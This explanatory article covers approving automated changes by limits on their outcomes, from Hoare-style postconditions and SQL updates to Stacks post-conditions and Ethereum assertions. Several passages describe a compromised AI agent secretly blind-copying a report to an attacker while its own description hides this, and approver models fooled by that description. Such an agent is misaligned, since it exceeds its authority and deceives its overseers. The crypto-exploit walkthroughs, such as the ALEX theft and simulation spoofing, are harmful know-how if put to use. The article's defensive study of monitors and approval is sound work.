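# Effect envelopes: approving an automated change by limits on its outcome

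## Approving an outcome instead of a command

An effect envelope is a set of limits on what an automated change may do to a system. The change may be a database update, a payment, a script that removes servers, or a series of commands from an AI agent (a program that lets a language model choose and run actions). In ordinary approval, a person approves the change itself, by reviewing a script or clicking "allow" under a proposed command. With an effect envelope, the approver states which outcomes are acceptable, and the system accepts the change only if its actual outcome stays within those limits, whatever commands produced it. The outcome includes both the resources the change used and the state delta, which is the difference between the system's state before and after the change.

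"Effect envelope" is not a settled term. Users of the Stacks blockchain attach "post-conditions" that limit what a transaction may send, Ethereum developers write "assertions" about transactions, and cloud engineers talk about limiting the "blast radius" of a change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "approved outcome" for the changes an approver accepts and "Effect Manifest" for the document that lists them. The word "effect" also varies in meaning. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) ties each approval to an "effect descriptor", a standardised record of the exact command and its arguments. This record is made before anything runs, so it contains no measurement of what the command did.

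### Command, effect and purpose

An approval can attach to the literal command, to its effect or to its purpose, and each can go wrong.

On 5 April 2022, the software company Atlassian deleted 883 of its customers' sites in 23 minutes while running a script meant to remove an app called Insight. The script had passed peer review. According to Atlassian's account of the incident, the reviewers checked which endpoint the script called and how it called it. That endpoint accepted identifiers for apps and for whole sites, and deleted whichever it received. The script contained site identifiers, which nobody had cross-checked, so running the approved command deleted the sites of 775 customers.

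A command can also be correct in one place and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to delete old build files and compile a program again. A file in the project defines what "clean" does, so the same command may delete only the `build/` folder in one workspace but the source code and repository history in another. An approver who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen. Reading more prompts does not help with this, and people may not read them closely anyway. The paper cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, though some of those approvals are presumably justified.

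Sometimes the approver sees only a description of the command. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers in a case where a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. All 15 approved the request when they read the agent's own description, which left out the blind copy, but refused it when they read a card that trusted software had generated from the actual call. European payment rules apply the same remedy to people by requiring the code that authorises a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Tying approval to the actual action in this way prevents a mismatch between description and command, but it doesn't help with `make clean`, where the approver already has the exact text.

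Approving a purpose, such as "cancel my reservation", leaves the agent to find the action that fits, and more than one may fit. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a test for when a request licenses an action. If the request assumes that the user has only one reservation, the agent may cancel it when a search that lists every match returns exactly one. If there are two, the agent may ask and act on the answer, or it may cancel one and mention the other while the user can still reverse the cancellation. Any other cancellation goes beyond what the request licenses. The paper cites a 1958 restatement of American agency law, under which an agent who ought to notice conflicting readings of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

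Approving the effect avoids the trouble with `make clean`, since deleted source code appears in the state delta whatever the command looked like. Safety then depends on the person who sets the limits. As Kodathala and colleagues note, a human can still approve a harmful effect that the screen displays accurately. Whether an effect is acceptable also depends on the task, since deleting a set of files may be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another. Someone still has to translate that purpose into limits, and a harmful effect that the limits don't cover will not be blocked.

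### Postconditions, invariants and frame conditions

The vocabulary for writing such limits comes from program verification. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that connects a program to the conditions before and after it. Computer scientists now write this "Hoare triple" as

{P} C {Q}

and read it as follows: if statement P is true before command C runs, then statement Q is true once C has finished. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The triple promises nothing about a program that never finishes, and Hoare's rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects.

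Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, for as long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. When it stops, the postcondition is

r < y and x = r + y × q.

The equation on the right is true before the first subtraction, because r equals x and q is 0. Each pass keeps it true, because r falls by y while y × q rises by y. A statement that stays true in this way is called an invariant, and Hoare's proof relies on this one. For approvals, an invariant is a statement that must be true before and after every change. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026) gives two examples from Amazon: all stored data is encrypted, and credentials never appear in logs.

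Hoare called his postcondition necessary but not sufficient for the program to be correct. It does not forbid overwriting x and y, so a program that ignores its input and sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 also satisfies it, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0.

A frame condition supplies the missing restriction by stating which parts of the state may change; all others must stay as they were. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) illustrates the need with a bank account. A deposit should raise the balance, but verification also requires knowing that it leaves the account number, the owner and most other properties unchanged. The paper credits this point to John McCarthy in 1969. Writing "this property equals its old value" for every property is impractical, so verification tools let the programmer list what an operation may modify and treat everything else as fixed. Programmers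 also get these lists wrong. When the ETH researchers ran an automatic analysis of changes, they found lists that named properties the code never altered, and a few changes that the lists had missed.

*What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012) gives a precise measure of how tight such a specification is. It treats the postcondition as a relation between the states before and after, which allows requirements such as "the balance rose by 50". The postcondition and frame together are complete if they allow exactly one final state for each starting state. An effect envelope need not be complete. For example, it may allow many outcomes as long as none of them changes the payroll table.

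Hoare wanted proofs that cover every run starting from a state where P is true. An effect envelope usually requires only a check on the values from a single run. There is little alternative when a language model supplies the behaviour, because no program text fixes what the model will return. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. They worked out what each call ought to guarantee without looking at the code that implements it, then compared that with the checks in the code. Programmers had put checks both before and after the call at 82% of these places, but only 5.3% of the places met every requirement.

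It also matters which state the check covers. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a Hoare-style contract to each tool an agent can call. The contract's postcondition tests the result the tool returns, and if the result passes, the system updates its own record of known facts. A tool that returned a well-formed answer but also deleted a customer's file would pass, because the file is outside that record.

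### The acceptance rule

These pieces combine into one rule. Let s be the state before the change and s′ the state after it. The system accepts the change if four conditions hold:

- Q(s, s′): the postcondition is true, so the change did what the approver wanted.
- I(s′): the invariant is true in the new state.
- Δ(s, s′) ⊆ A: the state delta Δ is contained in the permitted set A. This is the frame condition.
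- u ≤ R: the resources used, u, are at most the limit R, which may cap money, computing time or the amount of data read.

Of the four, only the postcondition requires a change. A command that did nothing would satisfy the other three if the invariant already held, but in real systems it often doesn't. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), on agents that edit security configurations, handles this by testing which invariants held in the old version of a file and requiring those same invariants in the new one. If any of them fails in the new version, the monitor blocks the write or refers it to someone.

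*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states the containment condition in nearly the same form, as Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), which means that the effects action a produces in state S must be among the effects requested for it. In the paper, the monitor must meet this condition because an altered tool may do more than its call suggests. The permitted set can also come with a blast-radius limit, which caps how much one change may affect, such as how many servers it removes.

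It is easy to write a resource limit that nothing enforces, even though this looks like the simplest of the four conditions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test in which the developers removed the code that enforced a time limit but left the declared limit in place. The run took 60.1 seconds, although the declared limit was 2 seconds. The developers suggest deleting the enforcement code for each limit and checking whether any test fails, a precaution that applies to every condition in the rule.

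### An update without its filter

Take a table of 10,000 customers, each with a different address. Customer 42 has moved to 5 Mill Lane, an address that no other customer has, and someone approves a change to that one address. The correct command in SQL, the standard database language, is

`UPDATE customers SET address = '5 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 42;`

The script that runs is missing everything from `WHERE` onward. According to the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, an update without that clause applies to every row in the table. If the approver had set a time limit of 5 seconds and the update took 0.2 seconds, the limit would not have stopped it.

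| Condition | Limit | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | Customer 42 has the address 5 Mill Lane | True | Pass |
| Invariant | Every customer has a unique number and a non-empty address | True | Pass |
| Frame condition | Only the address of customer 42 may change | 10,000 addresses changed, 9,999 of them outside the permitted set | Fail |
| Resource limit | At most 5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Pass |

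A tester who looked up customer 42 would find the right address and report success. The database would also report success, returning the ordinary completion message `UPDATE 10000` and no error.

A rule that the number in that message must equal 1 would have caught this mistake, but the number is a poor substitute for the state delta. According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE* page, the count includes matched rows whose values did not change. If three other customers had already lived at 5 Mill Lane, the count would still be 10,000, but the delta would contain 9,997 changed addresses. An update to the wrong customer could also give a count of 1. A database may also contain triggers, which are routines it runs automatically when a table changes. Zhang and colleagues describe an approved update to one invoice during which a trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Rereading the invoice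 would confirm the requested change but would not reveal the notification.

A system could instead check the form of the command. MySQL, another database system, has a safe-updates mode designed to prevent this accident. It rejects an update unless the command picks out rows by a key, such as the customer number, or includes a `LIMIT` on how many rows to change. This stops the faulty script above, but adding `LIMIT 10000` would satisfy the rule and still overwrite the whole table. The mode can also reject harmless commands, for instance when the database has to convert a text column to numbers and so cannot use its index to find the row. Checking the form is easy and catches the most common version of the error, but it does not measure the command's effect.

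### When the check takes place

A system can apply the acceptance rule to a predicted outcome before execution, or to the real outcome either before or after commit. Commit is when a change becomes durable or visible to others. *Cordon* (2026), which uses this definition for AI agents, counts an external effect as committed once the agent's system sends it to a user or an outside service.

A preview is a prediction that the approver receives before approving a change. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, produces a preview called a "plan" before it applies anything. For the faulty address update, a preview could count the rows that the command would match. Rejecting the change at this stage is easy because there is nothing to undo. However, a preview describes only what some model of the system expects. When Wu and colleagues compared kinds of evidence for an automated approver,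 predicted effects reduced harm but not the number of safe commands the approver blocked, whereas observed effects reduced both.

Even an accurate preview can be out of date by the time the change runs. Suppose the script selects customers by name, and at 10:00 the preview finds one Maria Ortiz. At 10:03 a second Maria Ortiz opens an account. When the approver clicks "approve" at 10:05, the command changes both customers' addresses. This is a stale check, one that was true when made but no longer holds when the system applies the change. Permission can also go stale. In another of Zhang and colleagues' invoice examples, the application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the vendor then goes on a blocklist. The command is the same, but nobody would approve it now. Their system ties each approval to a version of the task's state, so that a relevant change cancels it. Without that link,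 the check has to run again when the command runs.

The command itself may change between approval and execution. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and could measure this in eight. In four of those, something could still alter the command after it was approved.

Checking the real outcome before commit removes the need to guess what a change will do. Databases support this through transactions. The script opens a transaction, runs the update, compares the old and new rows, and then commits or rolls back. Rollback restores the earlier state, so all 10,000 customers would have their old addresses again. This check can also become outdated if another process writes to the same data between the comparison and the commit, so the database has to prevent or detect such writes.

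Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, does something similar for commands on a computer. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command while recording file changes and network attempts, and gives a short report of the effects to a separate language model. If that model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. On 682 tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, 6.7% ended harmfully with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended harmfully with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Each hidden-harm task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. These results are good evidence for observing effects before approving them, but weaker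 evidence for effect envelopes in the strict sense, because Caper's approver is a model that judges the report against the user's task, without a fixed list of permitted changes.

Caper also cuts the workspace off from the network while a command runs. Its snapshot covers local files, and restoring them would not retrieve data already sent to another machine.

After commit, a check can only detect a violation. The system can raise an alarm, stop later steps from building on the result, and sometimes offset the damage with a second action, called compensation. If the company in the example automatically emails customers whose address has changed, 9,999 people receive confirmation of a move they never made. An administrator can restore the table from a backup but can't recall the emails, so the company can only send another one to apologise.

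## Stacks: user-set limits on what a transaction may send

Stacks is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by computers that all process the same transactions in the same order. It also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can own assets and transfer them when someone calls one of their functions. Its currency is STX, and developers write its contracts in the language Clarity. *Blocks, Transactions, and Accounts* (Nelson and Blankstein, 2019) specifies that a Stacks transaction is all-or-nothing. If a contract makes nine transfers and the transaction then aborts, all nine are undone.

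The network can therefore run a contract, check what it moved and discard the result, much as a database can roll back the faulty address update. Users attach "post-conditions" to their transactions to specify when the network should discard the result. SIP-005, a Stacks Improvement Proposal by Nelson and Blankstein, presents post-conditions as a way to limit the damage from bugs in contracts, including undiscovered ones.

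### How a post-condition works

A Stacks post-condition limits what one account may send of one asset during a transaction, so it is narrower than Hoare's postcondition. It has four parts: the account, the asset, a comparator such as "at most", and a value. The account can belong to a person or a contract, so a buyer can also require the seller's account to send the item.

Nelson and Blankstein expected users or their wallet software to write the conditions. According to Stacks' *Overview* of the feature, the developer of an app's website usually writes them, in the code that builds the transaction. The user's wallet displays the conditions in readable form and asks the user to approve the transaction. The user's signature covers both the conditions and the contract call, so the contract cannot change the conditions. If the developer wrote no conditions, the wallet shows only a general warning.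 A dishonest developer could also write very loose conditions, and the user's only protection then is to notice in the wallet that they are loose.

The network runs the contract, totals what each account sent, and compares the totals with the conditions before committing the transaction. Because transactions have a fixed order, no other transaction can run in between and make the check out of date. If any condition is false, the whole transaction aborts, but the user still pays the transaction fee.

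The Stacks documentation illustrates this with a donation page. A user enters 5 STX, and the website attaches a condition that the user's account will send exactly that amount. Amounts are in millionths of an STX, so the developer would write something like

`Pc.principal(user).willSendEq(5000000).ustx()`

The contract's `donate` function accepts the amount as an argument but ignores it and transfers 100 STX. Neither the developer nor the user knows this. The wallet shows 5 STX, and the user signs. The network runs the contract, finds a transfer of 100 STX, and aborts the transaction because the amount does not equal 5 STX. The user loses only the fee.

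For STX and other interchangeable tokens, a condition can require the amount sent to be exactly, more than, at least, less than or at most a given value. The network adds up repeated transfers, so a contract that takes 20 STX and then another 10 needs a single condition for 30, as Stacks' *Examples* explains. If the exact amount is unknown, the app can set a range with one condition for the minimum and another for the maximum. Destroying tokens counts as sending them, but creating new ones does not. For a unique token (an NFT), such as a registered name, the only original conditions were that the account will send it or will not send it.

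It is easy to choose the wrong comparator. On a user's own account, a minimum confirms that a payment took place but does not limit the loss. If the donation page had required "at least 5 STX", the transfer of 100 would have passed. The Stacks developer tutorial *Implementation* includes a token example whose only condition is that the account sends at least 500.

### Allow, Deny and Originator modes

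The donation condition also doesn't cover the user's other assets, so a contract could take 5 STX as agreed and some other token as well. Each transaction therefore has a mode, which determines what happens to transfers that no condition covers. The listed conditions must be true in every mode.

| Mode | Unlisted transfer from the signer's account | Unlisted transfer from another account |
|---|---|---|
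| Allow | Permitted | Permitted |
| Deny | Transaction aborts | Transaction aborts |
| Originator | Transaction aborts | Permitted |

Deny mode is the default, and it makes the list of conditions a frame condition for assets. If the list is empty, no assets may move. In one example from the documentation, a user agrees to buy an NFT for 2 STX, and the developer writes conditions for those two transfers. The contract also tries to take some of the user's other tokens and to send the user some unwanted ones. These extra transfers abort the purchase in Deny mode, whereas in Allow mode it would go through and the user would lose the other tokens.

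Deny mode does not protect against a badly chosen comparator. A condition covers an asset if it names that asset and the account sending it, so "at least 5 STX" would still let the 100 STX through.

### Why users fell back on Allow mode

Deny mode requires a complete list of transfers, including those between contracts the user has never heard of. Suppose someone uses an exchange to swap one token for another. The exchange may send bitcoin-backed tokens to a second contract, which sends digital dollars to a third, and the route may depend on conditions when the transaction runs. If the developer leaves out one of these transfers, the swap aborts and the user still pays a fee.

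*Improved Post-Conditions* (2026), the proposal behind SIP-040, says that users of such apps ended up signing in Allow mode "just to make it work", and calls this a very bad habit to teach them. It gives no figures on how often this happened, but the incentive is clear enough. Signing in Allow mode also removes the protection where users need it most, since a complicated swap involves more unfamiliar code than a simple payment.

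Someone making a swap wants to limit how much of each token leaves their own wallet, and has no reason to care how the contracts trade among themselves. The proposed Originator mode therefore protects the account that signed the transaction as Deny mode would, and treats all other accounts as Allow mode would. For a swap, the developer could write one condition capping the STX the user sends at 1, and another capping the digital dollars the user sends. The contracts may then trade by any route, but the transaction aborts if they try to take a third token from the user.

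SIP-040 also added a "may send" condition for NFTs. Previously, an NFT condition could only require or forbid a transfer, whereas a condition such as "at most 10 STX" permits a transfer without requiring one. Stacks' tutorial describes a withdrawal from an exchange pool where a separate token represents the user's deposit in each price range. The contract destroys a range's token only if the withdrawal empties that range, and the app may not know in advance whether it will. A "may send" condition always passes, and its only use is to permit the transfer of that token without making the user switch to Allow mode.

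Stacks Foundation's *Stacks Community Approves SIP-039 (Clarity 5) with Unanimous Support* reports that holders of STX approved SIP-040 in March 2026 as part of a larger upgrade, with no votes against. While the proposal was under discussion, a forum participant had pointed out a problem with smart wallets, which are contracts that hold a user's money while an ordinary account signs the transactions. Originator mode protects the signing account, which may be nearly empty, but not the contract that holds the money. The participant wanted a way to name the account to protect. The reply was that a smart wallet should protect its own assets, using limits in its own code.

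Users can partly protect themselves by staying in Originator mode and adding a condition that caps how much STX the smart wallet sends, since a condition can name any account. However, any token they don't list could still leave the wallet. Full protection without listing every transfer depends on the wallet's programmers.

### Extending the conditions to staking

Holders of STX can "stake" them, locking them for a period to support the network in return for rewards. The locked STX stay in the owner's account, so a condition on how much STX the account sends does not cover staking. SIP-045, drafted in *PoX-5 Bitcoin Staking and Emission Schedule Alignment* (Di Luzio, Radcliff and colleagues, 2026), closed this gap when it took effect in July 2026.

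SIP-045 introduced two types of condition. A staking condition limits how much STX an account locks, using the same comparators as transfer conditions. A "PoX" condition (named after Proof of Transfer, Stacks' consensus mechanism) covers other changes to a staking position, such as unstaking. It states only that the account will, will not or may make such a change. A user who calls an unfamiliar contract can add a "will not" condition to prevent the contract from unstaking their STX as a side effect.

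The documentation's staking example requires the user to lock at least 1 STX, so a contract that locked the user's entire balance would pass unless the user also set a maximum. Adding the new conditions required changes to wallet software as well as to the network's rules. For instance, owners of Ledger hardware wallets needed a newer version of the Stacks app before they could sign transactions containing the new conditions.

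### What the conditions leave out

Post-conditions track who sent an asset and how much, but not who received it or who owns it at the end. The donation condition would still pass if the contract took exactly 5 STX and sent it to a thief instead of the charity. Nelson and Blankstein accepted this limitation because tracking what was sent takes little computation. The network can evaluate the conditions without reading any stored data, in time proportional to their number.

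For the same reason, post-conditions cannot guarantee that a buyer receives anything, as Hiro's *Deep Dive Post-Conditions* warns. The closest substitute is a condition on the seller. In an example from Stacks' tutorial, a contract must send at least 100 tokens, which a code comment describes as going to the user. But the condition has no field for the recipient, so the contract could send the tokens to someone else and the transaction would still commit.

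Stacks post-conditions cover only transfers and staking, so they also don't check changes to a contract's own records. If an exchange deletes its record that a user deposited 1,000 tokens, no token moves and no condition fails, although the user may no longer be able to withdraw the deposit. Ethereum developers, by contrast, have tools that can test everything a transaction changed.

Nelson and Blankstein suggest that users who want richer conditions deploy their own contract as an intermediary. For example, the intermediary could read the user's token balance, call the exchange, read the balance again and return an error unless it had risen by 100. In Clarity, an error from a public function cancels the changes it made. The intermediary would therefore check what the user received, but few people are likely to write and deploy a program to make a purchase.

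### The ALEX theft

On 6 June 2025, an attacker stole millions of dollars' worth of tokens from ALEX, an exchange on Stacks. Users had deposited the tokens in shared pools, and a contract called the vault held them. ALEX let anyone list a new token for trading if the token's contract matched an approved template.

ALEX's *Analysis of June 6 Security Incident* (2025) explains how a malicious token passed this test. The attacker first tried to deploy a harmless contract that matched the template. The deployment failed because the contract depended on another token that did not exist yet, but the blockchain still records failed transactions. The attacker then deployed a malicious contract under the same name and submitted the failed deployment as proof that the contract was safe. ALEX's code confirmed that the network had recorded the deployment but could not detect that it had failed, so it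 approved the malicious token.

The security company Halborn describes how the approved token emptied the vault. Clarity had a function, `as-contract`, that let a contract run code under its own authority, which a contract needs to pay out its own assets. During a swap, the vault used `as-contract` to call the token's transfer function, which was supposed to move only that token. But the attacker had written the transfer function, and because it ran with the vault's authority, it could also transfer the vault's STX and other tokens to the attacker.

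More than three years earlier, OpenIntents' *Protecting escrows* (2021) had publicly warned that a token contract called in this way could move any asset the calling contract held. The site Catamaran Swaps had disabled its general-purpose token swaps because of this risk.

ALEX blamed the theft on a limitation of Stacks, saying that Clarity contracts could not reliably detect failed transactions. The Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) rejected this. The function ALEX relied on reports whether the network has mined a transaction, not whether the transaction succeeded, and other exchanges on Stacks had avoided the mistake. Halborn attributed the theft to poor access controls in the vault. Rekt's *AlexLab*, an article by an anonymous author, denies that failed transactions had anything to do with it.

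These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The failed deployment let the token gain approval, and the vault's use of `as-contract` let the approved token take everything. Both were weaknesses in ALEX's design, even if Stacks had no convenient function for avoiding the first.

ALEX and Rekt also disagreed about the size of the loss. ALEX put it at $8,373,227, while Rekt added up the tokens in the attacker's transaction and got $16.18 million. According to Halborn, ALEX's list of stolen tokens left out aBTC, which Rekt valued at $5.43 million, and ALEX's own token, at $2.12 million. Without them, Rekt's total falls to $8.63 million, so these two tokens account for most of the difference. ALEX promised to reimburse users in full, but based on its own list.

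Post-conditions did not help the depositors because the attacker signed the transaction that emptied the vault and could choose its conditions and mode. Any strict conditions the depositors set when they made their deposits applied only to the deposit transactions. Once the vault held the tokens, only limits in ALEX's contracts could have protected them.

### Limits that a contract sets for itself

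Clarity 4, a new version of the language, introduced such limits a few months later. STX holders approved it in October 2025. According to the *Clarity 4 Proposal* (2025), one aim was to let a contract call any outside contract safely by rolling back the call if it moves more than the caller specified.

Stacks' *Functions*, the reference guide to Clarity, describes two functions that limit what code can do with an account's assets. A developer gives `restrict-assets?` an account, a list of allowances and some code. Clarity runs the code and then checks what left the account against the allowances. `as-contract?` applies the same check to the contract's own assets while the code runs under the contract's authority. It replaces `as-contract`, which had no limits. An allowance can cover an amount of STX or another token, specific NFTs, or staking. Anything without an allowance must stay where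 it is, as in Deny mode.

If the code exceeds an allowance, Clarity reverts the code's changes and returns an error. The error value identifies the first allowance broken, or is 128 if an asset with no allowance left the account. The contract can handle this error and continue, perhaps by trying a different exchange, whereas a broken post-condition aborts the whole transaction.

Stacks' *Contract post-conditions* shows a contract function that swaps one bitcoin-backed token, xBTC, for another, sBTC. The contract pays the customer inside `as-contract?`, with an allowance only for the amount of sBTC it owes. If ALEX's vault had paid out the attacker's token inside `as-contract?` with an allowance for that token alone, the malicious transfer function would still have run. But the vault's 8.4 million STX would have had no allowance, so Clarity would have reversed the transfer and returned error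 128.

Clarity 4 also addressed the other weakness in ALEX's design. The new function `contract-hash?` returns a fingerprint of the code under a given contract name, which an exchange can compare with the fingerprint of an approved template without relying on proof of an earlier deployment. The Stacks Foundation's *SIP-033 Update* (2025) reports that `contract-hash?` and `restrict-assets?` were especially important to the ALEX team, which was working on a new trading system.

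Clarity 6 later added an allowance for changes to a staking position. Without this allowance, the check rejects even a failed attempt to unstake. However, if an intermediate function returns an error, Clarity rolls back that function's effects, including the record of the attempt, so the check can no longer detect it. This does no direct harm, because the staking position is unchanged in either case, but developers cannot rely on the check to detect every attempt.

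Developers can also turn the protection off with the allowance `with-all-assets-unsafe`, which lets code inside `as-contract?` move everything the contract owns. The documentation recommends it only for code that the developer has reason to trust, and describes narrower allowances as preferable even then. A developer who finds the full list too hard to write may be as tempted by it as users were by Allow mode, although reviewers should at least notice its name. Existing contracts work as before, so they do not gain these limits automatically. Even a contract that uses the limits can send the right amount to the wrong person, because the allowances, like users' post-conditions, do not specify a recipient.

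## Ethereum: assertions over everything a transaction changed

Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, has no built-in equivalent of Stacks' post-conditions. Its transactions are also all-or-nothing, but a user who wants to limit an outcome has to rely on a contract that contains the check. The simplest such limit in use is a minimum on the amount the user receives in a token swap.

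### The minimum in a token swap

Many exchanges on Ethereum hold two tokens in a shared pool and set the price by a formula. In the simplest version, ignoring fees, every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and 3,000,000 USDC, a token worth one US dollar, and Alice sells 10 ETH. The pool then has 1,010 ETH, so it must keep 3,000,000,000 ÷ 1,010 = 2,970,297 USDC. Alice receives the remaining 29,703 USDC.

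If another user sells 50 ETH just before Alice's trade, the pool holds 1,050 ETH and 2,857,143 USDC, and her 10 ETH bring only 26,954 USDC. Attackers do this deliberately, then buy their ETH back for less once the victim's sale has lowered the price further. Alice therefore sends a minimum payout with her order. If she accepts a shortfall of 0.5%, the minimum is 29,554 USDC. The exchange's contract calculates a payout of 26,954 USDC, which is below her minimum, so it returns an error that undoes the swap.

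The minimum is a postcondition on one number, the payout. The contract checks it at the moment of the trade, so the age of Alice's price quote doesn't matter. An attacker can still take the 0.5% she was willing to lose, about 149 USDC. More seriously, Alice depends on the exchange's contract to enforce her limit. A malicious contract could ignore it, just as the donation contract on Stacks ignored the amount it was given. The minimum also doesn't protect any other token she owns.

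### Simulation spoofing

Many wallets offer a broader preview. They simulate the transaction on the current state of the blockchain and show the user which balances would change. The preview can be out of date by the time the transaction executes, and thieves have learned to cause this deliberately.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one user lost 143.45 ETH, then worth about $460,895, in such an attack in January 2025. SC World's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* describes the method. A fake website invites the user to claim a payout. The wallet simulates the claim and shows a small gain in ETH. Before the transaction runs, the attacker changes the contract's state so that the same call empties the wallet. To do this, the contract only needs a stored switch that determines whether the call pays the user or takes their funds.

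Simulation spoofing was still uncommon. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January*, it accounted for $471,000 of that month's total, so nearly all the spoofing losses came from this one victim. A better simulator would not have helped, because the simulation was accurate when the wallet ran it.

Developers discussed several remedies in a forum thread, *EIP-7906*. The server that receives a transaction from the wallet could check the outcome and drop the transaction if it looked wrong. But an attacker could copy the signed transaction and send it to a server that performs no check, and the state could change after the check but before the transaction entered a block. The user's account could instead run its own check at the end of the transaction. This works for specified balances, but it can't establish that nothing else changed. To rule out a new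 permission to spend Alice's tokens, for example, the account would have to check every possible spender for every token.

### How the proposed assertions work

Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-7906*, propose changing Ethereum itself so that a transaction can include code that inspects everything the transaction changed. An EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, and this one is still a draft. It depends on another proposal, EIP-8141, which divides a transaction into steps called frames. With both in place, a transaction would run as follows:

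1. In the validation frames, the account checks the user's signature, and the user or a sponsor approves payment of the fee. The network collects the maximum fee at this point.
2. The execution frames carry out the user's actions, such as the swap.
3. The assertion frames run code that examines the outcome. They are read-only, and no other kind of frame may follow them, so nothing can alter the outcome after the check.

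If every assertion frame finishes normally, the changes stand. If one fails, the network restores the state from just after the payment approval and skips any remaining assertion frames. This undoes everything in step 2 but nothing in step 1. A wallet must therefore never place an untrusted action before the approval, because an assertion could detect the damage but not reverse it.

The assertion code reads the outcome through a new instruction, `TXTRACE`. It gives access to five lists:

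| List | One entry for each | What the code can read |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | Account whose ETH balance changed | Balance before and after |
| Storage | Changed storage slot, a numbered cell in a contract's memory | Contract, slot number, value before and after |
| Code | Account whose program code changed | Fingerprint of the code before and after |
| Nonces | Account whose nonce changed, a counter that rises when the account sends a transaction or creates a contract | Counter before and after |
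| Events | Log message that a contract emitted | Contract, up to four searchable fields and any further data |

Each call to `TXTRACE` returns one value, so the code gets the length of a list and then reads the entries it needs. "Before" means the start of the transaction. Only net changes appear, so a slot that went from 5 to 9 and back to 5 is not listed.

In Alice's swap, suppose she starts with 12 ETH and the network collects a maximum fee of 0.01 ETH. The balance list shows 12 ETH before and 1.99 ETH after. Another `TXTRACE` call returns the fee, and the code subtracts it from the 10.01 ETH drop to confirm that the rest is exactly 10 ETH. Her USDC balance is stored in a slot in the USDC contract, so the code looks for that slot and requires the balance to have risen by at least 29,554. Unlike the minimum in the swap order, this check does not depend on the exchange's honesty.

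The same mechanism would deal with simulation spoofing. If the simulation shows a small gain, the wallet could attach an assertion that the user's ETH balance, excluding the fee, must not fall. The attacker could still change the contract after the simulation, but the network would revert the transaction if it broke the assertion.

### Allowing nothing else to change

With complete lists of changed balances and storage, an assertion can also include a frame condition. In *EIP-7906*, Forshtat suggests that wallets could have a built-in rule for token transfers, requiring that one balance falls by some amount, another rises by the same amount, and nothing else changes. Unlike Stacks' post-conditions, this rule would also catch a contract that altered its own records.

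Swaps without a fixed route are harder because nobody can list their changes in advance. The same problem led Stacks users to use Allow mode. Forshtat concedes that these transactions cannot use a rule that forbids any unlisted change, but guesses that they are a small share of the total. Another participant suspects they are more common, though neither has figures.

An alternative is to write the rule in terms of events. Contracts for standard tokens emit a `Transfer` event when tokens move and an `Approval` event when an owner lets someone else spend them. An assertion can require that no `Transfer` event names Alice as the sender, except for the token she is selling, whatever the route. Events are also easier to interpret than storage. The slot number for a spending permission is normally a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the owner and the spender, so code that finds an unexpected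 change in a slot often can't tell whose permission it holds, whereas the `Approval` event names both parties. But a contract can change its storage without emitting an event, or emit an event when nothing has changed, so Forshtat and colleagues treat balances and storage as the authoritative record. Event rules seem reasonable for well-known tokens, but not for an unfamiliar contract that may have been written to deceive.

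Later in the thread *EIP-7906*, one developer proposed declaring the permitted slots in advance and having the network block writes to any other slot as they happened. That would avoid the work of examining the changes afterwards. It would not by itself limit amounts, such as the total transferred, because a permitted slot could take any value.

### Why a failed transaction still costs gas

Gas is Ethereum's unit of computation. The sender sets a limit on how much gas a transaction may use, and the network deducts each instruction's gas from that limit as it runs. If the gas runs out, the network stops the code and undoes its changes, but keeps the fee for the work already done. This resource limit is unusually dependable because it doesn't rely on developers remembering to add enforcement code. But it limits only computation, and a transaction that steals all of Alice's USDC may use less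 gas than one that swaps some of it.

Under EIP-7906, the payer still pays for the gas used when an assertion fails, because the rollback does not undo the approval of payment. Otherwise, an attacker could fill a block with heavy computation, end it with an assertion designed to fail, and pay nothing. The computers running the network would do that work for free, and honest users would have no room in the block.

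This is a problem for sponsors, which are services that pay a user's fee in ETH and take repayment in another token. The sponsor pays during validation, but the repayment is usually one of the execution frames. If a user attached an assertion that was bound to fail, the network would undo the repayment along with everything else, but the sponsor would still have paid for the gas. The user would gain nothing else from this, but could drain the sponsor at no cost.

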